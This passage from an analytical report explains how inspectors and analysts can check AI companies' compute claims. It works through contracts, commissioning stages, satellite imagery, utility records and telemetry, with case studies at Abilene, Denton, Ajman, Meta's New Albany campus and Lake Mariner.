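The notes also tend to give one dollar total for the whole company, without sites or megawatts. A landlord can hand over a finished hall months before the tenant installs any servers, so lease commencement is better evidence of access to a building than of running chips. A chip lease is more informative because the customer normally gains use of the machines themselves.

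Cloud service contracts that contain no lease follow different rules. The customer may list its fixed commitments in a note, while the supplier reports contracted revenue it has not yet earned. The supplier's figure generally leaves out any period the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, so most of the $45 billion in the first Anthropic agreements should not have counted toward it.

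Press reports often give totals without making these distinctions, and within about a month they gave three different totals for Anthropic. Reuters reported $518 billion from the company's draft prospectus, with about 80% of that sum non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. UA.News, relaying a Fortune report on the later prospectus, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, including capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, MarketWatch reached up to $807 billion by adding potential spending on different terms.

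IBTimes UK also reports that Anthropic redacted the total amount in one disclosure of its long-term commitments. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires companies to file important contracts, but lets them redact terms that are not material to investors and that they treat as private. Companies must mark where they have redacted text, and SEC staff can ask for the full version. Companies usually don't have to file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless they depend heavily on them.

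A company may be able to legally redact contract details that aren't material to investors. These may include which building holds 20,000 of its chips and whether they arrive in March or May. Those details could be the most important ones in the contract for someone checking a claim about running capacity.

### Terms to read with confidential access

A regulator or auditor who can see the whole contract should start with six terms.

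- The critical IT load is the power that a landlord must supply continuously to the computers. It settles whether a megawatt figure includes cooling.
- Delivery dates show when capacity is due. The reviewer should also read the definition of delivery, because a powered hall, an installed rack and a tested cluster can be months apart.
- The ramp schedule shows how much capacity the customer should have each month. SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic and Google would pay reduced fees during their ramps, but a reviewer would need the number of chips at each step.
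- Expansion options let the customer take more capacity later. A company that includes them in its contracted total is counting power that nobody has yet agreed to buy.
- Subletting terms show whether the customer can pass the capacity to someone else. Without them, a reviewer may name the wrong user.
- Termination rights show how long the commitment is firm. Under the later agreements, Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027, according to Business Today.

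The reviewer also needs every amendment, because SpaceX and Anthropic signed or changed several agreements between May and October 2026. A reviewer with only the May contract would have had an accurate but outdated document.

### One megawatt in three totals

Several companies can truthfully count the same capacity. Suppose a building has 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4. The landlord reports 140 MW of facility power, while the cloud company that rents the building and the AI laboratory that uses the chips each report 100 MW. Adding the three gives 340 MW. Crusoe, Oracle and OpenAI fill these three roles at Abilene.

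SpaceX reported 1.7 GW of computing capacity on 30 September 2026, according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. That figure presumably includes the chips Anthropic rents, since SpaceX still owns them, so adding Anthropic's 300 MW at Colossus 1 would count that site twice. Google buys computing from SpaceX and sells computing to Anthropic, so a single chip could in principle appear in all three companies' totals. However, Google said it wanted the SpaceX capacity for its own Gemini service.

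Anthropic's commitment of up to $120.5 billion and the revenue SpaceX hopes to receive from it are the same payments, so adding them together would count the money twice.

Counting each chip only under its owner or only under its user avoids double counting. Owner totals are better for measuring how much hardware exists, while user totals are better for comparing AI laboratories. Epoch AI records both the owner and the user of each site, so readers can choose either method, but its user labels can depend on contracts, as they do at Colossus 1.

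### Checking telemetry against a lease

A lease is most useful for finding computing that telemetry leaves out. Suppose an AI laboratory gave an inspector complete records from three cloud companies and claimed that they covered all its computing. Even if every reading were accurate, the inspector would miss a fourth supplier. If that supplier had published a contract like SpaceX's, the inspector would know to ask about 325,000 more chips. The laboratory would then have to supply the missing records or show that it had never received the capacity.

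This works only if the other party publishes enough. SpaceX named Anthropic in its prospectus but not in its later quarterly filing. US accounting rules require a company to disclose when one customer provides at least a tenth of its revenue, but not to name the customer. A privately owned landlord may disclose nothing. A contract can therefore prove that a list of sites is incomplete, but the list may still be incomplete if no such contract has been published.

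Contracts can also help test a supplier's claims, because they show how much capacity it has promised. Robonomics estimates that Anthropic and Google together rent about 205,000 chips at Colossus 2, where the two clusters online in June had about 220,000. If Google's chips are at Colossus 2, the contracts would take 93% of the chips online in June, and SpaceX was also training its Grok 5 model there. SpaceX said it had enough capacity for its own models and Anthropic, but it probably needed the next phase to serve Google as well. The contracts gave SpaceX a strong reason to finish that phase on time, but they aren't evidence that it did.

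A contract also doesn't show whether the customer used the chips. Anthropic told investors that it must pay Google the difference if it spends less than it promised, and that similar terms apply to Amazon. Under such terms, Anthropic would owe the minimum whether or not it used the chips, so even a complete record of its payments wouldn't show how much it used them.

Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available computing, which would give it little reason to leave chips idle, but this is the company's own account and doesn't show what the chips at a particular site were doing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion spending on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took at least 66%. Those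 are shares of spending across the whole company. Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", so the chips at Colossus 1 could have been used entirely for research, entirely for customers, or for a different mix every day.

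## Ajman, Abilene and Denton: from construction to working chips

SpaceX could give Anthropic access to Colossus 1 within a month because the chips there were already running. Much of the capacity that AI companies rent has yet to be built, and the builder can announce progress at many points during construction. Three projects show how large the gap between an announcement and working chips can be: a data centre in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the Stargate campus in Abilene, and a former bitcoin mine in Denton, Texas. Outsiders can check these projects against satellite images, company accounts and statements to investors, but not against telemetry.

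### Seven stages

A site goes through roughly seven stages between bare ground and useful computing.

1. Builders put up the shell: foundations, steel frame, roof and walls.
2. Contractors install the power and cooling equipment.
3. The utility or an on-site power plant energises the building by connecting live power.
4. Engineers commission the equipment, testing it in steps until they have shown that the building can carry its load.
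5. The owner of the chips installs the racks and connects them to power, coolant and the network.
6. The customer tests the capacity and accepts it, which is often when billing starts.
7. The customer runs real jobs.

A large campus is usually at several of these stages at once. Companies use the same word, such as "delivered", for different stages.

Satellite images are most useful for the first two stages. The Federation of American Scientists lists the visible steps as site clearing, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding and then cooling equipment and substations. After that the outside of the building changes very little. The Federation puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months.

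### What commissioning proves

Engineers commonly divide commissioning into five levels. The numbering is an industry convention, and some firms add a level for design review or final handover.

| Level | What engineers do | What a pass proves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run generators, chillers and other large units at the factory | The unit met its specification before shipping |
| 2 | Inspect the equipment on arrival and after installation | The right unit arrived undamaged and matches the design |
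| 3 | Start each unit on site | The unit runs on the site's own power and controls |
| 4 | Test each system under load and with simulated faults | The cooling plant or backup supply, for example, reaches its design capacity |
| 5 | Run all the systems together and cut the main power | The building can carry its load through a failure |

A pass at level 5 is strong evidence of facility power, but it doesn't show whether any chips are installed. Engineers usually carry out the last two levels with load banks, large electric heaters that draw power and give off heat as servers would. During such a test, the utility's meter would record a full load and a thermal camera would show the chillers working even if the hall contained no chips. Because the tests are short, a month's average consumption is less misleading than the month's peak.

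Few commissioning reports become public. Outsiders usually learn of the tests from a sentence in an earnings call, where the company may say that a hall is "in commissioning" without giving the level.

### Ajman: a steel frame announced early

Khazna Data Centers announced its Ajman site in October 2024, with plans for 20 halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in all. Khazna said on 15 October that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before supports this. Each pixel covered ten metres, but that was enough to show the outline of the site and disturbed soil.

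Khazna's next claim was less well supported. On 21 April 2025 it said that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April had shown unfinished foundations, with large areas of bare ground at the eastern end, and the Federation concluded that the claim was inaccurate. The builders could have made progress in the 18 days between that image and the claim. Later images are better evidence, because they show that the steel frame was still nearing completion on 22 August. If Khazna meant the frame of the whole building, its claim was at least four months early.

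The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The phrase could also describe steel that a factory had finished but not yet shipped. An image showing that a frame isn't standing can't settle which meaning Khazna intended.

The completion date also moved. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, or by about January 2026. In April 2025 it gave December 2026 for an "initial project phase". That is about 15 months after the original opening date and 11 months after the original completion date. The delay to full completion is longer than 11 months if the initial phase covers only some of the 20 halls.

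Even without images, an outsider could have doubted the first date because it allowed less than a year from groundbreaking to operation. The later date, December 2026, is 26 months after the announcement, which is within the usual range. The images confirmed the doubt, as the latest visible progress on 13 November 2025, after the original opening date, was on the roof.

Fermi America said on its website in April 2026 that it had completed the first stage of construction at Project Matador in Texas, but Cleanview found no vertical construction on any of the data centre buildings and no progress when it compared images month by month. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* explains that Fermi could not raise the money to build because it had not signed a tenant. "First stage" has no fixed meaning, so Fermi's statement may have been true if that stage consisted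 only of groundwork. A single image would have shown what looked like an ordinary construction site, so Cleanview needed a series to see that work had stopped.

### Abilene: deliveries in one quarter

At Abilene the shells and cooling equipment are easy to see, and the uncertainty is about the chips. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, as telling investors on a September 2026 call that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in its first fiscal quarter (June to August). He also said that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 75% of total capacity, to the customer.

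State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* (2026), which documents a public count of AI chips, gives a target of 450,000 GPUs for the site. The 131,000 chips are 29% of that target, compared with 75% for buildings. These percentages don't conflict, because the 29% covers three months of deliveries and the 75% covers everything Oracle had handed over so far.

Earlier statements help to fill in the total. Magouyrk said the quarter's deliveries were 1.9 times those of the previous quarter, which implies about 69,000 chips between March and May. Converge Digest reported that Abilene had received more than 96,000 GB200s by Oracle's results for September to November 2025. Adding the three figures gives:

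96,000 + 69,000 + 131,000 = 296,000

The sum could be too low because it leaves out December to February. It could also be too high, because the first figure counts chips that the site had *received* and the other two count chips that Oracle had *delivered*. A rack that arrived in November and passed to OpenAI in April would be counted twice. The 200,000 chips that Oracle delivered from March to August are a safer minimum, since Magouyrk described both quarters in the same terms.

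The building count suggests little double counting. At Crusoe's maximum of 50,000 chips per building, six buildings would hold 300,000, close to the sum of 296,000. The timing also fits, with about 100,000 chips for the first two buildings and about 200,000 for the next four. However, every number in this comparison comes from Oracle or Crusoe.

The target of 450,000 chips exceeds the 400,000 that eight buildings would hold at 50,000 each. At about 2.17 kW per chip, 450,000 would need 977 MW of IT power, well above the 824 MW that Oracle's figures imply for the campus. The target may come from an older plan or count chips outside the eight buildings. Oracle had delivered about 66% of the chips if the target is right, or 74% if the buildings hold 400,000.

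None of these figures shows how many chips were running. State of AI Report sorts chips into deployed, installing and announced, and puts Abilene at "at least 131,000 installing" because it does not count delivery as operation. That is cautious, since Magouyrk also said that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, the model it had just released, at Abilene. If he was right, many chips there must have worked. But the training had to finish before the release, so those chips were probably from earlier deliveries, and his statement is weak evidence about the 131,000 chips from the summer.

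A building can also be handed over before all its chips are installed. According to Converge Digest, Oracle told investors that it spends no cash on large data centre facilities until they are complete and fit for purpose, and buys equipment after that. Magouyrk spoke of delivery to the customer, which suggests that the chips were in place, but he didn't say that every rack was. If the sixth building had been half full, Oracle could still have reported 75% of capacity as delivered while the campus had 69% of its 400,000 chips.

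The same question applies to Oracle's company-wide figures. Oracle reported delivering 850 MW and more than 300,000 GPUs, or at most 2.8 kW per chip, compared with about 2.1 kW at Abilene. The 850 MW may be facility power, in which case a peak PUE of 1.4 would leave 607 MW for IT equipment, or about 2.0 kW per chip. Alternatively, customers may have received some of the power before the chips. The period is also slightly unclear, because Oracle counts deliveries "since the end of Q4", which could include the first days of September.

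Magouyrk added that Oracle's GPU utilisation was 97.9%. He probably meant the share of chips under contract, not how close they ran to peak speed, so a chip that a customer rented and left idle would count as fully used.

### Denton: a delay in three accounts

Core Scientific, a bitcoin mining company that also rents out data centres, owns the Denton site. CoreWeave leases about 260 MW there and installs the chips, and OpenAI probably uses them. Both companies report to investors, so outsiders can compare their accounts of the same delay.

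The first 8 MW at Denton began running at the end of May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026), and Core Scientific planned another 40 MW by the end of June. Rain and wind then stopped contractors from pouring concrete for about 60 days over the summer, according to a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and cited in Wang's *Summer weather delayed CoreWeave Denton site as company sheds $33B* (2025). Wang adds that an alleged transformer fire may have caused further delay, and that CoreWeave put back completion by several months.

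CoreWeave discussed the problem on its earnings call on 10 November without naming the site. Fortune (2025) reported that its chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed "a third-party data-center developer who is behind schedule". CoreWeave's leaders repeatedly declined to identify the developer, according to Bisnow. According to Wang, Intrator first described a problem at one facility and later spoke of "systemic challenges", before the finance chief said that the delays involved a single provider. An investor could have concluded from the call that the problem affected one building, one provider or the whole industry.

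The table shows how much capacity Core Scientific could bill CoreWeave for at Denton. The December and March figures are from a transcript in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026), and the rest are from Epoch AI.

| Date | Billable or running | Share of 260 MW | Other evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2025 | 8 MW | 3% | Another 40 MW due within a month |
| 31 December 2025 | 67 MW | 26% | About half the campus had live power |
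| 2 March 2026 | About 130 MW | 50% | Core Scientific expected to finish by mid-year |
| 3 July 2026 | 262 MW | 100% | A satellite image showed no construction work |

In November, Intrator had said that the "overwhelming majority" of the delay should be over within the first quarter of 2026, according to Parameter. If Denton was the main cause, his forecast was optimistic, because half the site was still not billable in March. He may have meant only the capacity that CoreWeave expected by the end of 2025.

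The July figure is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI based it on the image and on a Core Scientific statement that the campus was operational by mid-year. In March, Core Scientific planned to connect power to the last buildings in the second quarter. If those buildings then needed up to 90 days of further work, some of the 262 MW could have become billable as late as September.

### Contracted, energised, billing

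The 90 days come from Core Scientific's definition of "energised", which meant that the power was live and the capacity was generally within 90 days of billing. In March 2026 its chief executive, Adam Sullivan, said that the company had energised about 350 MW across its sites but was billing for close to 200 MW. He said that in future it would report only billing capacity, which is a better guide to what customers can use.

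Core Scientific's Denton campus fits the definition. About half the campus had power at the end of December, and about half was billable 61 days later. All of the company's site in Marble, North Carolina, had power before the end of 2025, but the company didn't expect to deliver the third hall until the second quarter of 2026, at least 90 days later. Two sites in Oklahoma and Georgia, with 100 MW between them, were fully energised but still in commissioning.

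Core Scientific's site figures provide a check on its totals. The sites its operations chief listed, including Denton and Marble, add up to 572 MW, against 590 MW contracted to CoreWeave. The billable halls he listed add up to 167 MW, against a stated total of more than 185 MW. The energised halls, including one at Denton that was about to receive power, add up to 337 MW, against about 350 MW. One unlisted site of about 18 MW would explain all three gaps, so a simple arithmetic error is unlikely, but this check would not reveal a false figure for one hall.

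The accounts provide a more independent check on use. Core Scientific charged its data centre tenants $6.3 million for electricity in the last quarter of 2025. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that buys:

$6.3 million ÷ $0.05 ≈ 126 million kWh

Spread over the quarter's 2,208 hours, this is an average of 57 MW. A price of 4 cents would give about 71 MW, and 6 cents about 48 MW. An average in this range is plausible because Denton and Marble had 103 MW billable at the end of December, some of which had only recently become billable. The price is a guess and the fees cover every tenant, but a pass-through electricity charge is about the closest figure to metered power use in public accounts.

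Other figures in the same accounts would mislead an analyst. Core Scientific recorded $536 million of deferred revenue from data centre customers in 2025, mostly for capacity it had not yet provided, while its revenue from those customers was only $65 million. It also restated its accounts because they still included property it was going to demolish during the conversion from bitcoin mining. An analyst who used the book value of its property to roughly estimate installed capacity would have counted buildings and equipment that were due to be removed.

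CoreWeave reports contracted and active power for the whole company. Alpha Spread's *Q3-2025 Earnings Call* (2025) lists 590 MW active out of 2.9 GW contracted at the end of September 2025, or about 20%. By the end of June 2026, the active share had doubled to about 41%.

A transcript in AllMind AI's *Q3 2025 CoreWeave Inc Earnings Call* shows that CoreWeave also leased 590 MW from Core Scientific. The match with the 590 MW of working capacity from all of CoreWeave's suppliers is a coincidence, and most of the Core Scientific capacity was unfinished. Bisnow reports that CoreWeave contracted 840 MW with Core Scientific. That is 1.42 times 590 MW, about the expected ratio of facility power to IT power, so the two figures may describe the same leases.

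The size of the delay also depends on the measure. Particle's *CoreWeave Beats Q3 Revenue but Trims 2025 Outlook on Data-Center Delay* reports that CoreWeave lowered its target for active power at the end of 2025 from 900 MW to over 850 MW, a cut of less than 6%. But it cut planned capital spending for the year by about 40%, or $8.5 billion between the midpoints of its old and new ranges. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, $8.5 billion would pay for about 220 MW. CoreWeave may have been counting power as active before it had bought or installed all the chips, though changes in payment dates could also explain the difference.

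### Matching partial reports to telemetry

If an inspector compared telemetry from these sites with the public reports, many of the differences would come from the reports, even if every number in them were true.

Sites often have power for more chips than they have installed. In March 2026 Denton had about 130 MW of billable power and, by Core Scientific's account, more than 50,000 GPUs. At 2.17 kW per chip, that power could support about 60,000. The rest may have been held in reserve, or the last racks may not have arrived. At Marble that month, CoreWeave was still speeding up chip installation in halls that Core Scientific had already delivered. An inspector who expected 60,000 chips at Denton could wrongly conclude that 10,000 were missing from the telemetry.

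Reports can also count the same capacity twice as it moves from one stage to the next. Core Scientific's 350 MW of energised capacity included the nearly 200 MW it was billing for. Adding the two gives almost 550 MW, which looks plausible because it is close to the contracted 590 MW, but it overstates the energised capacity by more than half.

News of delays tends to come late. Storms hit Denton in the summer, CoreWeave told investors of a delay in November, and the press named the site in December. Between the storms and CoreWeave's announcement, an inspector relying on the published schedule would have expected chips in halls that did not yet have floors. Sometimes no correction follows. State of AI Report lists several projects whose target dates passed without confirmation that the chips were working, including a cluster of 13,800 chips for the French company Mistral that was due by the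 end of June 2026.

Sometimes only a later total may show that a claim is outdated. According to a press report, Aolani Cloud in Malaysia planned a cluster of 36,000 GB200s. In September 2026, the company said that adding 22,000 GPUs in 2027 would bring its total to over 48,000. That leaves about 26,000 GPUs before the expansion, too few to include the 36,000, so State of AI Report removed the older figure.

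Comparing any such report with telemetry requires matching the date, hall and stage before looking at the size of the difference. Suppose, for example, that telemetry for 31 December 2025 showed CoreWeave's servers at Denton drawing an average of 50 MW.

| Public figure used for comparison | Capacity | Telemetry as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted | 260 MW | 19% |
| Energised | About 131 MW | 38% |
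| Billable | 67 MW | 75% |

Only the last comparison is fair, and its result of 75% is within the 60–80% that Epoch AI considers typical. The first would make an honest company appear to have hidden four-fifths of its load. Using the March figure of 130 MW for a December reading, or leaving out a hall, would cause almost the same error as using the wrong stage. In March, for example, telemetry from Denton's northern buildings alone could have covered at most 90 MW of the campus's 130 MW.

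A difference that remains after matching needs an explanation. If the servers had drawn 80 MW on 31 December, they would have exceeded the billable capacity by 13 MW. CoreWeave might have been testing chips in a hall it had not yet accepted, which the acceptance records could confirm. If the reading came from a building meter instead of the servers, the extra load might have been heaters used in a commissioning test.

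## Meta's New Albany campus and former bitcoin mines: separating AI from other load

A building meter can also measure load from computers that don't run AI, such as ordinary cloud servers and bitcoin miners, and at some sites this load is larger than the AI load. Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, has both cloud and AI buildings, and TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site in Barker, New York, has both bitcoin mining and AI. Outsiders can check New Albany against images and permit files, and Lake Mariner against TeraWulf's financial reports, but neither company has published telemetry that would show how much of each site's load is AI.

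### Cloud buildings, AI buildings and tents

Meta brought five data centre buildings online at New Albany between 2020 and 2023, according to Cleanview, and then switched to designs meant for AI. Its AI project there, Prometheus, occupies 18 large weatherproof tents and newer permanent buildings, some of which belong to the data centre landlords QTS and Vantage. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* estimates that the parts operating on 31 August 2026 had 471 MW of IT power. That total seems to exclude the five older buildings, because Epoch AI counts only AI chips and rarely includes data centres that opened before 2024.

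The tents have their own power supply. Cleanview's *Meta New Albany (Socrates)* describes two gas plants, Socrates South and Socrates North, that have no connection to the grid. Other buildings on the campus use the grid, so grid records include Meta's cloud servers but not the AI chips in the tents.

| Record | Five older buildings | Permanent AI buildings | Tents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity for the campus | Included | Included | Missing |
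| Output of the gas plants | Missing | Missing | Included |
| Epoch AI's total for August 2026 | Apparently missing | Included if operating | Only the four operating |

Even among the grid-connected buildings, Meta's own electricity bills may leave out the ones QTS and Vantage own, if those companies hold the utility accounts. A figure for the whole business park would include Amazon and Microsoft data centres, which Epoch AI found there while looking for Prometheus.

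Floor area is a poor way to divide the load between the traditional buildings and the tents. Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*, a newsletter article, gives 2.5 million square feet for five traditional buildings and 1.3 million for seven tents, so a split by area would assign the traditional buildings about two-thirds of the electricity. But Epoch AI's figures imply about 26 MW of IT power per tent, and Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* puts each tent at about 125,000 square feet, which works out to roughly 200 watts per square foot. At that density, the five traditional buildings would need more than 500 MW, far more than cloud servers normally use in that much space.

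### What building-level records add

By 31 August all 12 tents in the north of the campus looked finished, but Epoch AI counted none of them because they did not have power yet. Counting them would have added about 308 MW and made the total 65% too high. In the south, an infrared video from the drone company RAAD showed hot roof vents on four of six tents.

Epoch AI checked the count of four tents in use against the power plant. Turbines rated at a total of 138.8 MW were running at Socrates South. That is 69% of the plant's 200 MW, close to the 67% of tents in use (four of six). But the match depends on the 200 MW figure. Cleanview found in the permit documents that the plant can produce up to 258 MW under its design conditions, which would lower the share to 54%. The turbines may also have been running below their rated output. The hot vents are better evidence that the four tents were in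 use, though they don't show how heavily the chips were being used.

The permit for Socrates South was a better guide to what was built than the permits in Memphis were. Ohio's siting board approved the plant in June 2025, the month construction began, and an image from April 2026 showed all 15 turbines listed in the permit, six of them unfinished. The dates for the tents conflict. Cleanview, citing city permits, says Meta started building five tents between April and June 2026, but Epoch AI saw five with power or cooling equipment beside them in January 2026. Cleanview may have meant 2025, or Meta may have obtained some permits late.

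### Which capacity figure is current

Published figures for New Albany range from 400 MW to more than 1 GW. The lowest, from Cleanview, covers only the rated output of the two gas plants. Epoch AI's figure of 471 MW covers AI equipment across the campus and is supported by an image from the same day.

A more recent Epoch AI ranking of data centres lists Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power. Epoch AI had projected the same figure for 30 November 2026, when it expected both gas plants to be fully working and eight more tents to have power. The projection relied mainly on published schedules. Drone images from 8 September showed the turbines at Socrates North in place but not running. Unless Epoch AI has obtained newer images, 471 MW is the latest figure supported by direct evidence that the equipment was running.

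An older figure looks similar but is misleading. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, reported that Prometheus drew roughly 691 MW, based on Epoch AI's analysis. Her article cites another Epoch AI estimate from November 2025, so the 691 MW figure probably dates from around then. Epoch AI's current timeline gives only 76 MW of IT power for mid-October 2025 and 368 MW for mid-January 2026. Even the January figure implies only about 515 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, so confusing IT power with facility power can't explain the whole difference. Epoch AI probably counted buildings that it now thinks were not yet operating.

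Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described Prometheus in July 2025 as the world's first AI cluster of more than 1 GW. When it reaches 1 GW depends on which power is counted. Epoch AI projects 868 MW of IT power in July 2027, or about 1,040 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, but it doesn't expect a gigawatt of IT power until July 2028. Meta's whole campus could reach 1 GW sooner. With 676 MW of IT power, Prometheus would need about 810 MW of facility power at the same PUE, and five older buildings of 38 MW each would bring the campus total to 1 GW. Someone who saw only the campus total could credit Meta with a gigawatt of AI computing a year or more too early.

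Meta's nuclear power deals are an even worse guide to how much electricity the chips at New Albany use. Cleanview lists 2.1 GW from the power company Vistra and a planned 1.2 GW campus from the reactor developer Oklo, together more than three times the IT power that Epoch AI projects for Prometheus in 2028. Vistra's power comes from existing plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania, and Oklo's may not arrive until around 2030.

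### Lake Mariner: bitcoin and AI at one site

On 30 September 2025, Lake Mariner had 245 MW of energised capacity for bitcoin mining and 22.5 MW, only 8% of the total, for what TeraWulf calls high-performance computing, the data centre space it rents to AI cloud companies such as Fluidstack. An analyst who assumed that the whole 267.5 MW was facility power for AI would infer about 88,000 chips, at a peak PUE of 1.4 and 2.17 kW per chip, but the 22.5 MW could support only about 10,400.

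TeraWulf (2026) reports that the rented capacity grew to 81 MW by 30 June 2026 and 102 MW in early July, with another 336 MW under construction. Its rental income provides a partial check on the June figure. TeraWulf's lease with the cloud company Core42 covers 72.5 MW and is worth about $1.1 billion over ten years, or roughly $1.5 million per megawatt each year. At that rate, the $31.9 million that TeraWulf earned from data centre leases between April and June 2026 corresponds to about 84 MW, slightly more than the 81 MW it reported, perhaps because tenants also pay for other services. The check relies on TeraWulf's own unaudited accounts.

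The accounts are much less useful for estimating mining load. Mining revenue fell 73%, from $47.6 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $12.8 million in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that mining load fell too, but revenue also depends on the price of bitcoin and on how many other miners compete for it.

Dividing costs by an electricity price, as with Core Scientific's fees, yields a rough estimate of the mining load. TeraWulf's *WULF MINING* gives a target of about 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. In the second quarter of 2025, before TeraWulf had any data centre rent, its cost of revenue was $22.1 million. If all of that was electricity, it would buy:

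$22.1 million ÷ $0.045 ≈ 491 million kWh

This averages 225 MW over 2,184 hours, which is plausible for a site that had 245 MW of mining capacity that September. TeraWulf had sold its stake in another mine in October 2024, so the other mine doesn't distort the result.

The same method fails for 2026. It gives about 24 MW for the first quarter and 126 MW for the second, although mining revenue was about $13 million in both. A fivefold change in mining load would almost certainly have changed the revenue. Grid operators often pay miners to switch off when electricity is scarce, and such payments could have reduced the recorded cost in the first quarter. Some of the second quarter's cost may have come from the data centre business.

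### Why a conversion may not show on the meter

A mine's grid connection limits its total load, and its owner has little reason to leave any of that capacity unused. The owner can keep mining in one building while contractors prepare another for AI, then switch off mining equipment that draws a similar amount of power when the AI chips start. If TeraWulf had done this at Lake Mariner, its total load could have stayed near 267.5 MW while the AI share rose from 8% to at least 38%. A record of the total load would have shown almost no change, even though AI computing had more than quadrupled.

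Load can also fall long before any AI equipment arrives. Core Scientific planned to demolish mining property at some of its sites, which leaves a gap between the old load and the new. Epoch AI found a Texas state record of plans to convert existing mining buildings at Denton. A drop in electricity use during such work doesn't show how much AI computing the site will have, and the later recovery could come from more miners, AI chips or both.

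Hourly load readings can help separate bitcoin mining from AI. Miners can shut down within minutes when electricity becomes expensive, while an AI company with costly chips usually wants to keep them running. If a site's load regularly falls from 200 MW to 120 MW during price spikes, the missing 80 MW is probably mining. The remaining 120 MW could still include miners on a fixed-price contract, so this method gives a better lower limit for mining than for AI.

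### Reconciling a meter with telemetry

Suppose a site contains one AI building and one building of older cloud servers. Its meter averages 120 MW over a month, and its PUE for that month is somewhere between 1.2 and 1.35. The operator's telemetry reports 62 MW for AI, and outside engineers estimate that the cloud servers use 20 to 30 MW. The checker first converts the meter reading into IT load:

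120 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 89 MW

120 ÷ 1.2 = 100 MW

Subtracting the known uses leaves the unexplained load:

Lowest: 89 − 62 − 30 = −3 MW

Highest: 100 − 62 − 20 = 18 MW

A negative remainder is physically impossible, so at least one of the figures behind it is wrong. If the PUE was 1.35 and the telemetry is correct, the cloud servers can't have used more than about 27 MW.

The range includes zero, so the telemetry could be complete. The data are also consistent with 18 MW of unreported load, enough to run about 8,300 chips at 2.17 kW each. That is 29% of the roughly 28,600 chips that the reported 62 MW would support. A checker could therefore be right to call the telemetry "consistent with the meter" and still miss a large cluster.

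The middle of the range is about 7 MW, so the checker has a reason to look further. The table adds invented readings from three more sources, with the measured PUE assumed to apply to both buildings.

| Evidence added | Reading | Unexplained IT load | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3 to 18 MW | 0–8,300 |
| Measured PUE for the same hours | 1.28 | 2 to 12 MW | 800–5,400 |
| Inventory of the cloud servers | 24–26 MW | 1 to 14 MW | 400–6,500 |
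| Meter on the AI building | 88 MW | 3 to 11 MW in that building | 1,500–5,200 |
| Measured PUE and inventory | 1.28 and 24–26 MW | 6 to 8 MW | 2,600–3,600 |
| All three | As above | About 7 MW in the AI building | About 3,100 |

The building meter is useful because it measures only the AI building, which leaves the cloud servers out of the calculation. However, an operator could put unreported chips among those servers. The inventory addresses this if the inspectors write it themselves, but if the operator supplies it, the checker is comparing two of the operator's own records.

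With all three sources, the range for the remainder no longer includes zero. Unreported chips could explain it, but so could a difference in definitions. If the 62 MW covers only the servers, it leaves out network switches and other IT equipment. Epoch AI usually allows 14% for that equipment, which would add almost 9 MW, more than the whole remainder. An allowance of 11% would explain the remainder almost exactly. The checker should ask what the telemetry covers before concluding that 3,100 chips are unreported.

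### Idle chips and installed capacity

Estimates based on electricity use can also undercount a site's chips. The 62 MW in the example would correspond to 28,600 chips only if every chip ran at full power all month. At the typical 60% to 80% of capacity, the site would have about 35,700 to 47,600 chips, so an estimate that assumes full power could miss as many as two in five.

The same problem affects the unexplained load, because the limit of 8,300 chips applies only if the unreported ones are busy. If an idle chip and its share of the server use 0.4 kW, then 5,000 idle chips would use 2 MW, about as much as 920 busy ones, and the checker could easily overlook them. Unpowered chips would not appear on any meter.

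Idle chips make little difference when checking a company's claim about how much computing it used during the month. But if the claim is about how many chips it has, or if a rule limits how many it may own, an electricity meter can miss most of a violation, and inspectors need purchase records or a physical count.

### Weather, batteries and on-site generation

Weather changes the meter reading even when the computers do the same work. If the IT load in the example stays at 94 MW while the PUE moves from 1.15 on a cold day to 1.35 on a hot one, the meter reading rises from about 108 to 127 MW. A checker who used a PUE of 1.28 throughout would wrongly infer that the IT load had risen by almost 15 MW, equal to about 6,800 chips, so the PUE and the meter reading must cover the same hours.

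Batteries cause shorter-lived errors. A battery charging at 20 MW for an hour adds 20 MW to the meter reading, which the checker could mistake for about 7,200 more chips at a PUE of 1.28. Discharging at the same rate lowers the reading by 20 MW. These errors mostly cancel out over a month, except for the energy lost in charging and discharging, so monthly averages are safer than single readings.

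Batteries at New Albany could also distort estimates based on turbines. Cleanview counted 45 battery containers at each gas plant and estimated about 86 MW of battery capacity per plant, assuming they are the same Tesla model Meta uses at another site. If that estimate is right, the batteries at Socrates South could have supplied or absorbed more than half as much power as the turbines RAAD saw running could produce. A single image can't show whether the batteries were charging or discharging.

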